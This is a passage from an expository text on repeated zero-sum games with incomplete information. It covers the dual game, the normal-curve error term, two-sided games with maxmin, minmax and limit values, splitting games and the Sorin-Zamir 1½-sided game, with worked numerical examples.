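For one round of Game B, player 1 plays Top in state a and Bottom in state b, so the value is the smaller of p and 1 − p, or ½ at even odds. For two rounds at even odds, suppose player 1 plays the row that matches the state with probability s ≥ ½ in the first round. Player 1 then earns s/2 in that round. Player 2's belief moves to s or 1 − s, so the second round is worth 1 − s. The total, 1 − s/2, is largest when s = ½, so player 1 should reveal nothing in the first round and use the secret in the second, for a total of ¾. The same calculation gives a total of 1 for three rounds. The value per round falls from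 ½ to ⅜ to ⅓, and it approaches ¼ as the number of rounds grows.

The value is always concave in the prior p. If player 2's strategy is fixed and player 1 replies as well as possible in each state, the resulting payoff is an average of one number per state, weighted by the prior. With two states, its graph is a straight line. Player 2 picks the strategy whose line is lowest at p, so the value is the lower edge of a family of straight lines, which is concave.

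Concavity also explains why the value never rises with T. Suppose we already know that v_T is nowhere above v_{T−1}. In the recursive formula, split the T remaining rounds' worth of v_T into T − 1 parts and one part. Replacing v_T by v_{T−1} in the T − 1 parts can only raise the total. The one left over is the expected value of v_T at the posterior, which concavity limits to v_T(p). What remains is the recursive formula for T rounds, so

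(T + 1) v_{T+1}(p) ≤ T v_T(p) + v_T(p) = (T + 1) v_T(p).

The same argument without the replacement step shows that v₂ is at most v₁, which starts the chain.

### The dual game

Only player 1 can use the recursive formula to plan a whole game. Player 1 chooses x and can therefore compute the next belief (Gensbittel and Oliu-Barton, 2014, *Optimal strategies in repeated games with incomplete information*). Player 2 can find a first move from the formula, but the second move depends on that belief, which player 2 cannot compute without knowing x.

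Bernard De Meyer solved this problem in *Repeated games, duality and the Central Limit Theorem* (1996) by using a dual game, in which player 1, rather than chance, picks the state and pays a fee that depends on the choice. Player 2 knows the fees but not the state, and has no posterior to compute because there is no prior.

The fees come from the tangent to the T-round value at p, in the same way as the long-run targets. With these fees, player 1 gains nothing overall from any choice of state, so an optimal strategy for player 2 keeps the payoff in each state at or below that state's fee. Since the fees average to v_T(p) under the prior, this strategy is also optimal in the original game.

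The fees can be treated as allowances for the whole game. After each round, player 2 subtracts from each state's allowance the expected payoff in that state of player 1's row against player 2's own mix. Player 2 knows everything needed for this subtraction. The remaining game is a shorter dual game with these new allowances.

In the two-round Game B at even odds, the allowance is ¾ in each state. Player 2 first plays Left or Right with equal probability. If player 1 opens with Top, this gives player 1 an expected ½ in state a and 0 in state b, leaving allowances of ¼ and ¾. Player 2 then plays Left with probability ¼, so Top gives player 1 exactly ¼ in state a and Bottom gives exactly ¾ in state b. If player 1 opens with Bottom, player 2 then plays Left with probability ¾. Player 1 gets at most ¾ in either state, which is the value found above.

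The number of possible histories grows exponentially with the length of the game, but player 2 needs only the number of rounds left and one allowance per state. *Efficient Strategy Computation in Zero-Sum Asymmetric Repeated Games* (2017) applies this to discounted games. *Security Strategies of Both Players in Asymmetric Information Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* (2017) extends it to games whose state changes, and calls the allowances regrets.

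### The normal curve in the error term

In general, v_T(p) − cav u(p) is at most of order 1/√T. Zamir's example shows how player 1 can earn an advantage of that order. Its payoffs are as follows.

| | State a | State b |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 3, −1 | 2, −2 |
| Bottom | −3, 1 | −2, 2 |

If player 1 ignores the state, the value is 0 at every prior. Player 1 can guarantee 0 by playing each row with probability 1/2, and player 2 can hold player 1 to 0 by playing Left with probability (2 − p)/4. Player 1 can therefore profit only by using its private information about the state.

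Suppose player 1 makes the two rows equally likely overall, but plays Top more often in state a. The belief then moves up or down by the same amount, d. Player 1's expected payoff is 3d − 2d = d in the left column and −d + 2d = d in the right column, so it equals the size of the movement. No other way of choosing the rows earns more than the expected movement in the belief.

Player 1's total profit is thus the distance that the belief travels in T rounds. If the belief starts at even odds, its total expected squared movement is at most ¼. If player 1 could reach this limit in equal steps of 1/(2√T), the belief would travel √T/2. It cannot travel quite that far, because it must stay between 0 and 1, so the steps have to shrink near the ends.

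Mertens and Zamir (1976) found the exact limit in *The normal distribution and repeated games*. As T grows, √T × v_T(p) approaches the height of the standard normal curve at the distribution's p-quantile, the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. This height is about 0.40 at even odds and 0.18 when p is 0.1 or 0.9. At even odds, player 1 earns about 0.04 per round over 100 rounds and 0.004 over 10,000, while the total rises from about 4 to about 40.

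De Meyer used the dual game to show that the normal curve comes from the central limit theorem, by which sums of many small random steps are approximately normal. Mertens and Zamir (1995), in *Incomplete Information Games and the Normal Distribution*, extended the result to repeated games with any two 2 × 2 matrices. With more states, the belief can move further. *The Maximal Variation of Martingales of Probabilities and Repeated Games* gives examples with d states where the error is of order √(log d)/√T, so the general bound from the entropy argument has the right order in both d and T.

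### When the total profit stays bounded

Player 1 gains much less in some games. Suppose in state a the payoffs are 1, 0 for Top and 0, −1 for Bottom, and all the signs are reversed in state b. The value without information is again 0 at every prior. At even odds, player 1's best plan is to play Top in state a and Bottom in state b. This earns ½ in the first round and nothing afterwards, however long the game lasts.

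Sandomirskiy (2015), in *On repeated zero-sum games with incomplete information and asymptotically bounded values*, explains the difference by looking at how player 2 would play if nobody knew the state. In this example, player 2 would then play Left if state b is more likely and Right if state a is more likely. A small change in belief usually leaves that choice unchanged, so player 1 gains nothing by revealing a little. In Zamir's game, player 2's best mix changes with every change in belief, so player 1 gains by revealing even a little.

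For games whose value is 0 at every prior when neither player knows the state, Sandomirskiy proves that player 1's total profit stays bounded if some finite set of mixed actions includes an optimal one for player 2 at every prior. The bound is the size of that set times the largest difference between two states' payoffs for the same pair of actions. If player 2's optimal mixed action is unique and varies over some range of priors, the total profit grows like √T, given a further condition that rules out degenerate cases.

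In De Meyer and Saley's model of financial markets, an asset is worth 0 or 1, and only one trader knows which. In each round both traders name a price, and the one with the higher price buys a unit from the other at that price. If prices can take any value, the informed trader can reveal information through arbitrarily small price changes, and their total profit over T rounds grows like √T. If there is a smallest currency unit, every price change reveals a substantial amount of information, and the total profit stays bounded.

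### If player 1 moves first in each round

Jean-Pierre Ponssard and Shmuel Zamir showed in 1973 that the error term disappears if the players move in turn rather than simultaneously, with player 2 seeing player 1's row in each round before choosing a column. The value then equals cav u(p) for any number of rounds, where u is now the value of the average matrix with player 1 moving first.

For the upper bound, suppose player 2 knows player 1's strategy, as the minmax theorem allows. If player 2 could also see the row before choosing a column, player 2 would update the belief and pick the best column for it. Player 1 would then earn at most u at that belief, and so at most cav u(p) on average. With simultaneous moves, player 2 has to choose a column before seeing the row, which is why player 1 can earn more.

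Player 1 reaches cav u(p) by splitting the prior once through the choice of row and then repeating that row. If the same row is best at two posteriors, player 1 can merge those posteriors without loss, because the worst-case payoff of a fixed row is concave in the belief.

| Game at even odds | Simultaneous, one round | Simultaneous, long-run limit | Player 1 first, any length |
|---|---|---|---|
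| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | ½ | ¼ | 0 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 1 |

In Game B, player 1 loses the whole long-run value by moving first, because staying silent works only if player 2 cannot see the result of the coin toss. In Game C, moving first does not reduce player 1's long-run value, because player 1 repeats one row anyway.

### One strategy for many weightings

Players may be unsure how much weight to give each round. Neyman calls two weightings close if each round gets nearly the same weight under both. An average over 1,000 rounds is therefore close to an average over a million, since neither gives any round a weight above 0.001. A game has robust optimal strategies if, for any tolerance, each player has a single strategy that is nearly optimal for all weightings in any sufficiently small neighbourhood, with nearly the same payoff under each. Neyman states without proof that every zero-sum one-sided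 repeated game has them. The theorem for stochastic games does not cover this case, because player 2 cannot see the state.

The strategies that achieve the uniform value are enough for very patient weightings. The harder weightings put substantial weight on a few early rounds and spread the rest over a distant future. In Game B at even odds, suppose round 1 has weight ½ and the other half is spread evenly over N later rounds, where N is large but unknown. Player 1 earns ¼ overall by staying silent. Revealing everything in round 1 earns ½ in that round and nothing afterwards, which is also ¼ overall.

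Player 1 does better by playing the matching row with probability ¾ in round 1. This earns ⅜ in that round and moves the belief to ¾ or ¼. At either belief, Player 1 can then ignore the state and earn 3/16 per round, for an overall payoff of 9/32, or about 0.28.

Player 2 can hold player 1 to the same payoff by tossing a coin in round 1 and then using a tally with new targets. After Top, the targets are 1/16 in state a and 9/16 in state b. Player 1 then gets at most ½ × ½ + ½ × 1/16 = 9/32 in state a and ½ × 9/16 = 9/32 in state b, plus an error that vanishes as N grows. After Bottom, player 2 swaps the targets. Neither player needs to know how large N is.

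## When each player knows something the other does not

In the one-sided game, player 1 can decide before round 1 how much to reveal and never needs to reconsider. If player 2 also has private information, the best amount for each player to reveal depends on how much the other has revealed, so each would like the other to reveal information first.

In the standard two-sided model, chance draws two facts, k and l, independently. Player 1 learns k and player 2 learns l. The state is the pair (k, l), and each pair has its own payoff matrix. Otherwise the model is the same as in the one-sided game.

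Player 2 has a belief p about k, which only player 1's moves change, and player 1 has a belief q about l, which only player 2's moves change. Player 1 can split p, and player 2 can split q in the same way. The non-revealing value u(p, q) is the value of the one-round game in which player 1 ignores k and player 2 ignores l.

### A game in which both players want to go second

Mertens and Zamir published the following example, here called Game D, in 1971. Player 1's secret is a or a′, and player 2's is b or b′. Player 1 chooses between two rows and player 2 among four columns.

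| Player 1's payoffs | b | b′ |
|---|---|---|
| a | top row 0, 0, 0, 0; bottom row −1, 1, 1, −1 | top row 1, −1, 1, −1; bottom row 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| a′ | top row −1, 1, −1, 1; bottom row 0, 0, 0, 0 | top row 0, 0, 0, 0; bottom row 1, −1, −1, 1 |

Let p be the probability of a and q the probability of b. The top row has nonzero payoffs only in the states (a, b′) and (a′, b), which have probabilities p(1 − q) and (1 − p)q, and the payoffs in those states have opposite signs. The top row of the average matrix is therefore (p − q) times (1, −1, 1, −1). Similarly, the bottom row is (1 − p − q) times (1, −1, −1, 1).

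The four columns contain every combination of signs, so player 2 always has a column in which neither entry is positive. Player 1 can only choose the row with the smaller loss, which gives

u(p, q) = −min(|p − q|, |1 − p − q|).

This formula is easier to read in terms of how far each belief is from ½. With d₁ = |p − ½| and d₂ = |q − ½|, it becomes u = −|d₁ − d₂|. If both secrets start at even odds, d₁ and d₂ measure how much each player has revealed, from 0 for nothing to ½ for everything. Player 1 wants the two amounts to be equal and player 2 wants them to differ, so whoever chooses second has the advantage.

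### What each player can guarantee

Aumann, Maschler and Stearns found the maxmin and minmax of the infinitely repeated game. Write cav_p for the operation cav applied to a function of p while q stays fixed, and vex_q for vex applied to a function of q while p stays fixed. Then

maxmin = cav_p vex_q u(p, q) and minmax = vex_q cav_p u(p, q).

The maxmin is never above the minmax, but the two can differ.

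The player who commits first determines the outer operation. For the maxmin, player 1 commits to a strategy and player 2 replies. Player 2 can begin by ignoring l, so that their play reveals nothing about it, and wait for player 1 to reveal information about k. The total movement of p is bounded, so p eventually settles near some belief. From then on, player 2 is in effect the informed player in a one-sided game. Since player 2 is the minimiser, the value of that game is vex_q u at the settled p. Player 1 can only choose how to spread the settled beliefs around the prior, and the best average is cav_p vex_q u. For the minmax, the players swap roles.

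The amount that player 1 reveals can depend on player 2's columns, so player 2 has to choose them carefully while waiting. Renault describes the tool for this, the informational content of player 1's strategy, which is the largest total expected squared movement of p that any play by player 2 can cause. Player 2 can come arbitrarily close to this maximum with a deterministic strategy that ignores l but may respond to player 1's rows. After that, nothing player 2 does can make p move much further.

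To find the maxmin of Game D at even odds, we first compute vex_q u(p, ½) for each p. At p = ½, u is −|q − ½|, which is highest in the middle and −½ at both ends, so vex_q u is −½. At p = ¼, u is −¼ when q is 0, ½ or 1 and never lower, so vex_q u is −¼. At p = 0, u is already convex in q and equals −½ at q = ½. As a function of p, vex_q u(p, ½) is therefore M-shaped, with peaks of −¼ at p = ¼ and p = ¾. The maxmin is its cav at p = ½, which is −¼.

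The minmax is 0. The function u is never positive, and u(p, q) = 0 when p = q and when p = 1 − q. Those two values of p average to ½, so cav_p u(½, q) = 0 for every q, and taking vex_q of this constant leaves it unchanged. Since the maxmin is −¼, Game D has no uniform value.

Player 1 guarantees −¼ by revealing half of what there is to reveal, so that d₁ = ¼ and the gap between d₁ and d₂ is at most ¼ whatever player 2 does. This takes one split, which moves p to ¼ or ¾. Player 1 then needs the tally from the previous section, because player 2 knows l and player 1 does not. Suppose p = ¼. Averaged over k, the top row gives ±¾ if l is b and ±¼ if l is b′. In the bottom row, the payoffs are larger in absolute value if l is b′. Player 1 tracks the average payoff for b and for b′, with a target of −¼ for each, and plays Bottom if the average for b is further below its target and Top otherwise.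 In each row, a column that is bad for player 1 under b is good under b′, so player 2 cannot push both averages below −¼ in the long run.

If player 2 knows player 1's strategy, player 2 can hold the payoff to −¼ by waiting until p settles. Player 2 then reveals l completely if p is between ¼ and ¾, and otherwise continues to ignore l. In both cases, d₁ and d₂ differ by at least ¼.

Player 2 can secure 0 without using l. In every state and row, the payoffs in columns 1 and 2 add up to 0, so choosing each of these columns with probability 1/2 gives an expected payoff of 0.

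If player 1 knows player 2's strategy, player 1 can get 0 against it. Player 1 tosses a coin to choose a row at each stage until q settles, then picks one row to repeat from then on, choosing Top with probability q if the secret is a and 1 − q if it is a′. Player 2's belief becomes p = q after Top and p = 1 − q after Bottom. In both cases, the repeated row has an expected payoff of 0 in every column.

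Under some conditions on the signals, the results also hold when the players see signals instead of each other's moves. Mertens and Zamir (1980) extended the maxmin and minmax formulas to this larger family of games in *Minmax and maxmin of repeated games with incomplete information*.

### Why long finite games still settle

The value v_T(p, q) of the T-round game is concave in p, for the same reason as in the one-sided game, and by symmetry it is convex in q.

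In Game D at even odds, the value of a single round is −½. Player 2 plays column 1 if l is b and column 2 if l is b′. Whatever player 1's secret is, each row then gives a payoff of 0 or −1 with equal probability. In a long game, player 2 cannot use l so freely, because player 1 would learn it.

Mertens and Zamir proved in 1971 that v_T approaches a limit v as T grows, even in games with no uniform value. The limit is the only continuous function that solves both of these equations:

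v = cav_p min(u, v)

v = vex_q max(u, v)

Tomala sketches the argument. Suppose that player 1 ignores k as long as u is at least v at the current beliefs, and plays optimally from then on once u falls below v. While player 1 ignores k, p does not change. Player 1 therefore earns at least an average of max(u, v) over the beliefs q that player 2 brings about, up to a small error. Those beliefs average to the prior, so this average is at least vex_q max(u, v), and so is v. For the upper bound, v is convex in q and never above max(u, v). Since vex_q max(u, v) is the largest function with both properties, v cannot exceed it. This proves the second equation, and the first follows by exchanging the players.

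If l has only one possible value, vex_q changes nothing. The second equation then reduces to v = max(u, v), so v is at least u. The first equation therefore becomes v = cav u, the result for one-sided games.

Koessler, Laclau and colleagues (2022) state the equations in terms of splitting in *Splitting games over finite sets*. Besides being concave in p and convex in q, v must satisfy two conditions:

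- Where v is above u, player 1 can split p into beliefs at which u and v are equal, and v stays the same on average.
- Where v is below u, player 2 can split q in the same way.

Where u = v, neither player needs to reveal anything.

### The limit value of Game D

In Game D at even odds, u is 0, which is good for player 1, so player 2 has to act. Player 2's best move is to reveal half, which moves q to ¼ or ¾. If player 1 then stayed silent, the payoff would be −¼.

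Player 1 could reveal the same amount, so that d₁ = d₂ = ¼ and u = 0. But player 2 could then split again, for example by moving q from ¼ to 0 or ½ with equal probability. If q becomes 0, player 1 reveals everything and gets 0. If q returns to ½, player 1 has revealed too much and cannot undo it, so the payoff is −¼. The average is −⅛, and player 2 can lower it to about −0.15 with a better split.

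Player 1 does better by moving p only as far as ⅜ or ⅝, so that d₁ = ⅛. The payoff is then −⅛, and player 2 has no profitable reply. If player 2 moves q from ¼ to 0 or ½, player 1 gets 0 or −⅛, respectively. The limit value at even odds is therefore −⅛, midway between the maxmin and the minmax.

Solving the equations for all priors gives three cases:

- If d₁ ≤ ⅛ and d₂ ≤ ¼, then v = −⅛.
- If d₂ ≥ ¼ and d₁ ≤ 2d₂², then v = 2d₂² − d₂.
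- Otherwise, v = 2d₂√(2d₁) − d₁ − d₂.

The graph of u consists of flat pieces, but the graph of v is partly curved. This cannot happen in a one-sided game with two states, because a string stretched over straight segments is also made of straight segments.

### Why the equations have only one solution

The proof is simplest if each belief takes only finitely many values. Suppose p and q can only be 0, ¼, ½, ¾ or 1, and a player who reveals something moves the belief to one of its two neighbours with equal probability. A solution v must be concave in p and convex in q. Where v is above u, it must equal the average of its two neighbours in p, and where v is below u, the average of its two neighbours in q. The table gives u and then v for Game D. Beliefs equally far from ½ have the same values, so they share a row or column.

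| | q = 0 or 1 | q = ¼ or ¾ | q = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0 or 1 | u = 0, v = 0 | u = −¼, v = −¼ | u = −½, v = −½ |
| p = ¼ or ¾ | u = −¼, v = 0 | u = 0, v = −⅛ | u = −¼, v = −¼ |
| p = ½ | u = −½, v = 0 | u = −¼, v = −⅛ | u = 0, v = −⅛ |

For example, v is below u at p = q = ¼, so v is the average of its neighbouring values in q, which are 0 and −¼.

Koessler and colleagues show that v is unique. Suppose there are two solutions, v and w. Consider the pair of beliefs at which v − w is largest, choosing the one with the smallest p + q if there are several. If v is above u there, then v equals the average of its values at the two neighbouring points in p, while w, which is concave in p, is at least the average of its values at those points. The gap v − w is therefore at most the average of the gaps at the two neighbours. Neither of those gaps can exceed the maximum, so both equal it. But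 one of the neighbours has a smaller p + q, which contradicts the choice of the pair.

So v is at most u at this pair. The same argument in q shows that w is at least u there, so v − w is at most 0 at its maximum. Exchanging v and w gives the reverse inequality, so the two solutions are equal.

The grid also provides a way to compute v. Once we guess where v is above u and where it is below, the conditions become a system of linear equations. If the guess is wrong, the solution violates at least one of the conditions. The number of possible guesses grows very quickly with the size of the grid. Koessler and colleagues prove that when each secret has two possible values, the solutions on finer and finer grids converge to the exact v.

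### How fast the values converge

Renault gives a bound of order 1/√T on the error |v_T − v|, the same order as in one-sided games. No general bound can shrink faster, because Zamir's one-sided example, where the error is of this order, is a special case of the two-sided model.

The error is again smaller when the players take turns. Ponssard and Sorin, in *Some Results on Zero-Sum Games with Incomplete Information*, consider games in which player 1 moves first in each round and player 2 sees the move before replying. An explicit formula then gives the value. It starts with the expected payoff and works backwards through the rounds, taking the minimum over player 2's moves, then vex, then the maximum over player 1's moves, then cav. In these games v_T never falls as T grows, and the error is at most a constant divided by T. In one-sided games with turns, there is no error.

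*The value of Markov Chain Games with incomplete information on both sides* (2012) shows that the equations also hold in one case where the players' private information changes over time, which a later section covers.

### The splitting game

The equations contain only beliefs and u, with no rows or columns. Sorin and Laraki therefore introduced a simpler game in 2001 and 2002 in which the players directly choose how the beliefs move. In each round of this splitting game, player 1 chooses a splitting of p and player 2 simultaneously chooses a splitting of q. Chance then draws the new beliefs from the two splittings, both players see them, and player 1 receives u at the current beliefs.

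This leaves out what a player gains in a round by using a secret before the opponent can react. As Oliu-Barton (2016) notes in *The Splitting Game*, that gain is negligible in the long run, just as in the one-sided game.

If Game D allowed each player only one splitting, chosen simultaneously at even odds, the value would be −¼. Player 1 would choose d₁ = ¼, and player 2 would reveal everything or nothing with equal probability. With further rounds, the value rises to −⅛, because player 1 can respond after seeing how much player 2 has revealed.

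Oliu-Barton proves that the splitting game has a uniform value, equal to v, and that each player has an optimal strategy under which the beliefs stop moving after the second round. In Game D, player 2 splits in the first round and player 1 in the second. If players can move only to neighbouring beliefs, the beliefs may take much longer to settle. Koessler and colleagues give an example on a four-by-four grid in which optimal play circles around the four inner cells and leaves the circle with probability ½ at each step, so the beliefs may still be moving after any fixed number of rounds.

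The splitting game has a uniform value, while the repeated game may not, because both players in the splitting game see p and q and can respond when the other reveals something. In the repeated game, player 1 sees which columns player 2 plays but can work out q only by knowing player 2's strategy. Player 2 likewise needs to know player 1's strategy to work out p. For this reason, as Gensbittel and Oliu-Barton point out, neither player can use the recursive formula to plan their play in a two-sided game.

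The splitting game also models two parties competing to influence a third, a problem economists study as information design. Suppose two firms each commission public tests of their own product, and a buyer chooses after seeing the results. Each firm in effect chooses a splitting of the buyer's belief about its product, and u(p, q) is player 1's payoff when the buyer acts on the beliefs p and q. If the firms can keep commissioning tests indefinitely and only the buyer's final beliefs matter, the value is again v.

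### Why it matters that revelation is irreversible

Laraki and Renault (2017) ask in *Acyclic Gambling Games* how much of this depends on beliefs. In a gambling game, each player controls a position, such as their wealth in a casino, and chooses among lotteries over their next position. Both players see both positions, and the payoff depends on both. A splitting game is the special case in which the positions are beliefs and the lotteries are splittings.

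A player cannot withdraw information once it is revealed. Revealing information can move the belief from ¼ to either 0 or ½, but it can never reduce the average distance from ½. Laraki and Renault generalize this to the condition that some quantity falls on average whenever a player's position moves, however many steps the move takes. If the condition holds for at least one player, the values converge as the players become more patient, and the limit solves a generalized version of the Mertens-Zamir equations.

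In one of their examples, this condition fails. Two players stand on a circle of six points, and each can stay or step to a neighbouring point in every round. Player 1 gets 1 whenever the players are at most one step apart, and 0 otherwise. The value is 1 if they start that close, because player 1 can follow player 2 forever, and 0 if they start further apart, because player 2 can keep away forever. The limit exists, but it does not solve the equations, since any solution would have to be constant on the circle.

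If the condition holds for single steps but not for sequences of steps, the values may not converge. Laraki and Renault give an example in which each player has only finitely many positions.

### Which number is the solution?

At even odds, the long-run value of Game D is −¼, −⅛ or 0, depending on what a long game is taken to represent.

Under Aumann and Maschler's approach, which is meant for players who do not know when the game will end, Game D has no solution. The best player 1 can guarantee is −¼, and the best player 2 can guarantee is 0.

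The 1971 theorem of Mertens and Zamir supports the other approach, which starts from games with a known length. If both players know that there will be 10,000 rounds, they should expect v_T, which is close to −⅛. The limit of v_T exists in every game of this kind, even when the uniform value does not.

The candidates differ because in an infinite game player 2 can ignore l for a million rounds, until player 1 has nothing more to reveal, without changing the long-run average payoff. In a game with a known end, each round of silence at even odds gives player 1 a payoff of 0, which is better for player 1 than −⅛. If player 2 waits for half the game, the payoffs from that half are already fixed at 0.

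The objection to the limit is that the strategies achieving it depend on T. Player 1 can secure about −⅛ in a 10,000-round game with a plan made for that length, but no single plan secures it in every long game. The limit is therefore the right prediction for talks with a deadline that both sides know. Without such a deadline, no strategy guarantees −⅛.

### When the two secrets are related

So far, k and l have been independent, but in practice secrets are often related. For example, two oil companies that test neighbouring plots learn about the same underground field. If one reveals its results, outsiders also learn something about the other's.

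The general model has a single set of states, and each player knows only which group of states contains the true one. Suppose there are three states. Player 1 can tell whether the state is 1 but cannot distinguish 2 from 3, and player 2 can tell whether it is 3 but cannot distinguish 1 from 2. If player 1's moves reveal that the state is 1, they also reveal that player 2 was told "1 or 2", so player 2 has no private information left.

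Player 1's moves can change the odds between state 1 and the other two, but not the odds between states 2 and 3, because player 1 acts the same way in both. In general, a player's moves multiply the probabilities of all the states in one of that player's groups by the same factor. Each player can therefore reach only a limited set of other beliefs from any given belief.

The formulas for the maxmin and minmax and both equations for v still hold with new definitions of cav and vex. Renault defines cav for player 1 as the smallest function above the given one that is concave on each set of beliefs that player 1 can reach, and defines vex for player 2 in the corresponding way.

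Gensbittel and Oliu-Barton describe the same restriction by splitting the joint probabilities into the probability of each k and the probability of each l given k. Player 1's moves change only the first part, so the value is concave in that part when the second is held fixed.

Suppose one player's secret is a or a′ and the other's is b or b′, so there are four possible states. The odds ratio is the product of the probabilities of (a, b) and (a′, b′) divided by the product of the other two probabilities. Ponssard and Sorin note that neither player can change this ratio during play. Independent secrets have an odds ratio of 1, so they stay independent however much the players reveal.

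Ponssard and Sorin use the three-state structure for a one-round game in which player 1 moves first. Top always gives a payoff of 0. Bottom gives 1 if player 2 answers with Left. If player 2 answers with Right, Bottom gives 2 in state 2 and −1 in states 1 and 3. Suppose the states are equally likely.

In state 3, player 2 knows the state and answers Bottom with Right, so player 1 loses 1. If player 1 plays Bottom only when the state is 2 or 3, then player 2 can also identify state 2 and answers Left, so player 1 gains 1 in that state. The gain and the loss cancel, so player 1's expected payoff is 0.

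Player 1 does better by also playing Bottom in state 1 half the time. If player 2 has been told "1 or 2" and sees Bottom, player 2 now thinks state 2 is twice as likely as state 1. Player 2 then loses 1 by playing Left and an expected ⅔ × 2 − ⅓ × 1 = 1 by playing Right, so neither choice is better. Player 1 gains 1 with probability ⅓ + ⅙ = ½ and loses 1 with probability ⅓, for an expected payoff of ⅙, which is the value of the game. If player 1 played Bottom more often in state 1, player 2 would respond with Right and player 1's payoff would fall.

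In longer games, the players can again compute optimal strategies by using dual games, in which one player chooses their own secret and has an amount deducted from their payoff for that choice. De Meyer and Marino extended this method to independent secrets on both sides in 2005. When the secrets are related, Gensbittel and Oliu-Barton found that Player 2 has to keep track of a weight as well as the deductions, because otherwise the dual game has no recursive formula.

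## Knowing the payoffs but not what the opponent believes

A player can know every payoff and still not know something the opponent knows, like the seller facing a buyer with a secret appraisal. Sorin and Zamir (1985) studied the simplest repeated game of this kind in *A 2-Person Game with Lack of Information on 1½ Sides*. Despite the "1½" in the title, the game has double-sided private information, and in general it has no value.

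### The model

Before round 1, chance picks the prior probability of state a, which is r with probability λ and s otherwise, and only player 2 learns it. Chance then draws the state, a or b, using that prior, and only player 1 learns the result. The players then repeatedly play the matrix game for that state and see each other's moves. Both know λ, r, s and the matrices.

Player 1 therefore knows the payoffs but doesn't know whether player 2 started with belief r or belief s. In the Aumann-Maschler game, player 1 can always calculate player 2's current belief, but here the same calculation gives two possible beliefs, one for each starting belief.

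The order of the two draws makes no difference. If λ = r = ½ and s = 1, for example, the same probabilities arise when a good is sound with probability ¾ and the buyer has it secretly appraised. The appraisal proves two thirds of sound goods to be sound, and is inconclusive for the rest and for all faulty goods. A buyer with an inconclusive result thinks the good is sound with probability ½. The seller of a sound good does not know whether the buyer has proof.

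### The state of nature and the state of the world

Sorin and Zamir use this game to distinguish two meanings of "state". The state of nature is the true payoff matrix, which is what "state" has meant so far. The state of the world also includes what each player believes about the matrix, what each believes about the other's beliefs, and so on. The game has four states of the world.

| State of the world | Probability | If λ = r = ½ and s = 1 |
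|---|---|---|
| State a, prior r | λr | ¼ |
| State b, prior r | λ(1 − r) | ¼ |
| State a, prior s | (1 − λ)s | ½ |
| State b, prior s | (1 − λ)(1 − s) | 0 |

Player 1 knows the state of nature but only part of the state of the world. Sorin and Zamir conclude that the results for one-sided games apply only if the informed player knows the state of the world.

The two secrets are also related. In the numerical case, player 1 knows that the prior is r if the state is b, but gives probability ⅓ to r and ⅔ to s if the state is a. Sorin and Zamir argue that related secrets are the typical case. A player's type usually includes beliefs, and player 1's view of player 2's beliefs will usually depend on what player 1 knows about the payoffs.

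In *Formulation of Bayesian analysis*, Mertens and Zamir built a model in which a single type captures a player's whole hierarchy of beliefs about beliefs. Each type corresponds to a probability distribution over the state of nature and the opponent's type. A game with finitely many states of the world can approximate any game of this kind. In the 1½-sided game the hierarchy is short, because everything beyond player 2's starting belief is common knowledge.

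### What each player can guarantee

The maxmin and minmax formulas for related secrets apply here, and Sorin and Zamir calculate the results. Let p be the probability that an observer assigns to state a when the observer knows both strategies and sees the moves but knows neither secret. If neither player uses private information, player 1 gets u(p).

For the minmax, player 1 waits, as in Game D, until player 2's moves have revealed all they will about the prior. What remains is the ordinary one-sided game, which is worth cav u(p). Player 2's moves can spread p anywhere between r and s. Since cav u is concave, spreading p out lowers its average, so player 2 does best to reveal the prior completely. This gives

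minmax = λ cav u(r) + (1 − λ) cav u(s).

If chance told player 1 the prior as well, the game would be one-sided and have exactly this value.

For the maxmin, player 2 waits until player 1 has finished revealing information about the state. By then, player 1's choices of rows have moved the belief that began at r to some r′ and the belief that began at s to some s′. Player 2 can now spread p anywhere between r′ and s′, which holds player 1 to the vex of u on that interval. Player 1 would like to choose r′ and s′ separately but cannot, because both types of player 2 update on the same rows.

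### A game that player 1 cannot exploit

In Sorin and Zamir's example, u is positive only when p is between ⅜ and ⅝. Game E, with the following payoffs, gives a function of this shape.

| Player 1's payoffs | State a | State b |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 5, −3 | −3, 5 |
| Bottom | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

At belief p, Top gives Player 1 an expected payoff of 8p − 3 in the left column and 5 − 8p in the right column. Player 1 can always get 0 by playing Bottom, so u(p) is the smaller of the two Top payoffs when both are positive, and 0 otherwise. It peaks at 1 when p = ½. A string pulled tight over this graph runs straight from 0 at p = 0 up to 1 at p = ½, then straight down to 0 at p = 1.

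Let λ and r be ½ and s be 1, as in the appraisal example. Player 2 then either knows that the state is a or considers the two states equally likely. The minmax is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½.

The maxmin is 0. The observer starts with p = ¾, where u is 0, so player 1 can get a positive payoff only by making state b look likely enough to bring p below ⅝. The observer's odds start at 3 to 1 in favour of a and must end below 5 to 3, so the evidence must multiply them by less than 5/9. The type of player 2 with prior ½ sees the same evidence but starts at 1 to 1, so it ends with odds below 5 to 9, a probability below 5/14 (about 0.36). This is less than ⅜, so Top earns a negative payoff against Left.

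Player 2 can therefore play Left if the prior was ½ and Right if it was 1. Top loses against both, so player 1 can do no better than play Bottom and get 0. The same evidence that moves the observer's belief into the profitable range moves this type's belief out the other side of it.

Player 1 could instead stay silent and keep playing Top, hoping to profit from the type with prior ½. Both types then play Right. Top earns an average of 1 against the type with prior ½ but loses 3 against the type that knows the state, for an overall payoff of −1. Because both types play the same column, player 1 never learns which type the opponent is.

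If player 1 knew player 2's strategy, ½ would be within reach, but the right reply depends on that strategy:

- If player 2 reveals the prior in round 1, player 1 should stay silent about the state. Top then earns 1 if the prior was ½, and Bottom earns 0 if it was 1.
- If player 2 ignores the prior throughout, player 1 should reveal state a two thirds of the time when it holds, and play Top forever otherwise. This moves the observer's belief to 1 or ½ with equal probability, so player 1 earns 0 or 1.

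The second reply does badly against a player 2 who uses the prior. When player 1 doesn't reveal the state, the type with prior ½ lowers its belief in state a to ¼ and plays Left, so player 1 loses an average of 1 per round. The type that knows the state plays Right, and player 1 loses 3 per round.

| Who learns the prior in Game E | Maxmin | Minmax |
|---|---|---|
| Neither player | ½ | ½ |
| Both players | ½ | ½ |
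| Only player 2 | 0 | ½ |

In the first row, player 2 has no private information, and the game is an ordinary one-sided game with a prior of ¾. In the second row, player 1 knows everything player 2 knows.

### When the gap is small or disappears

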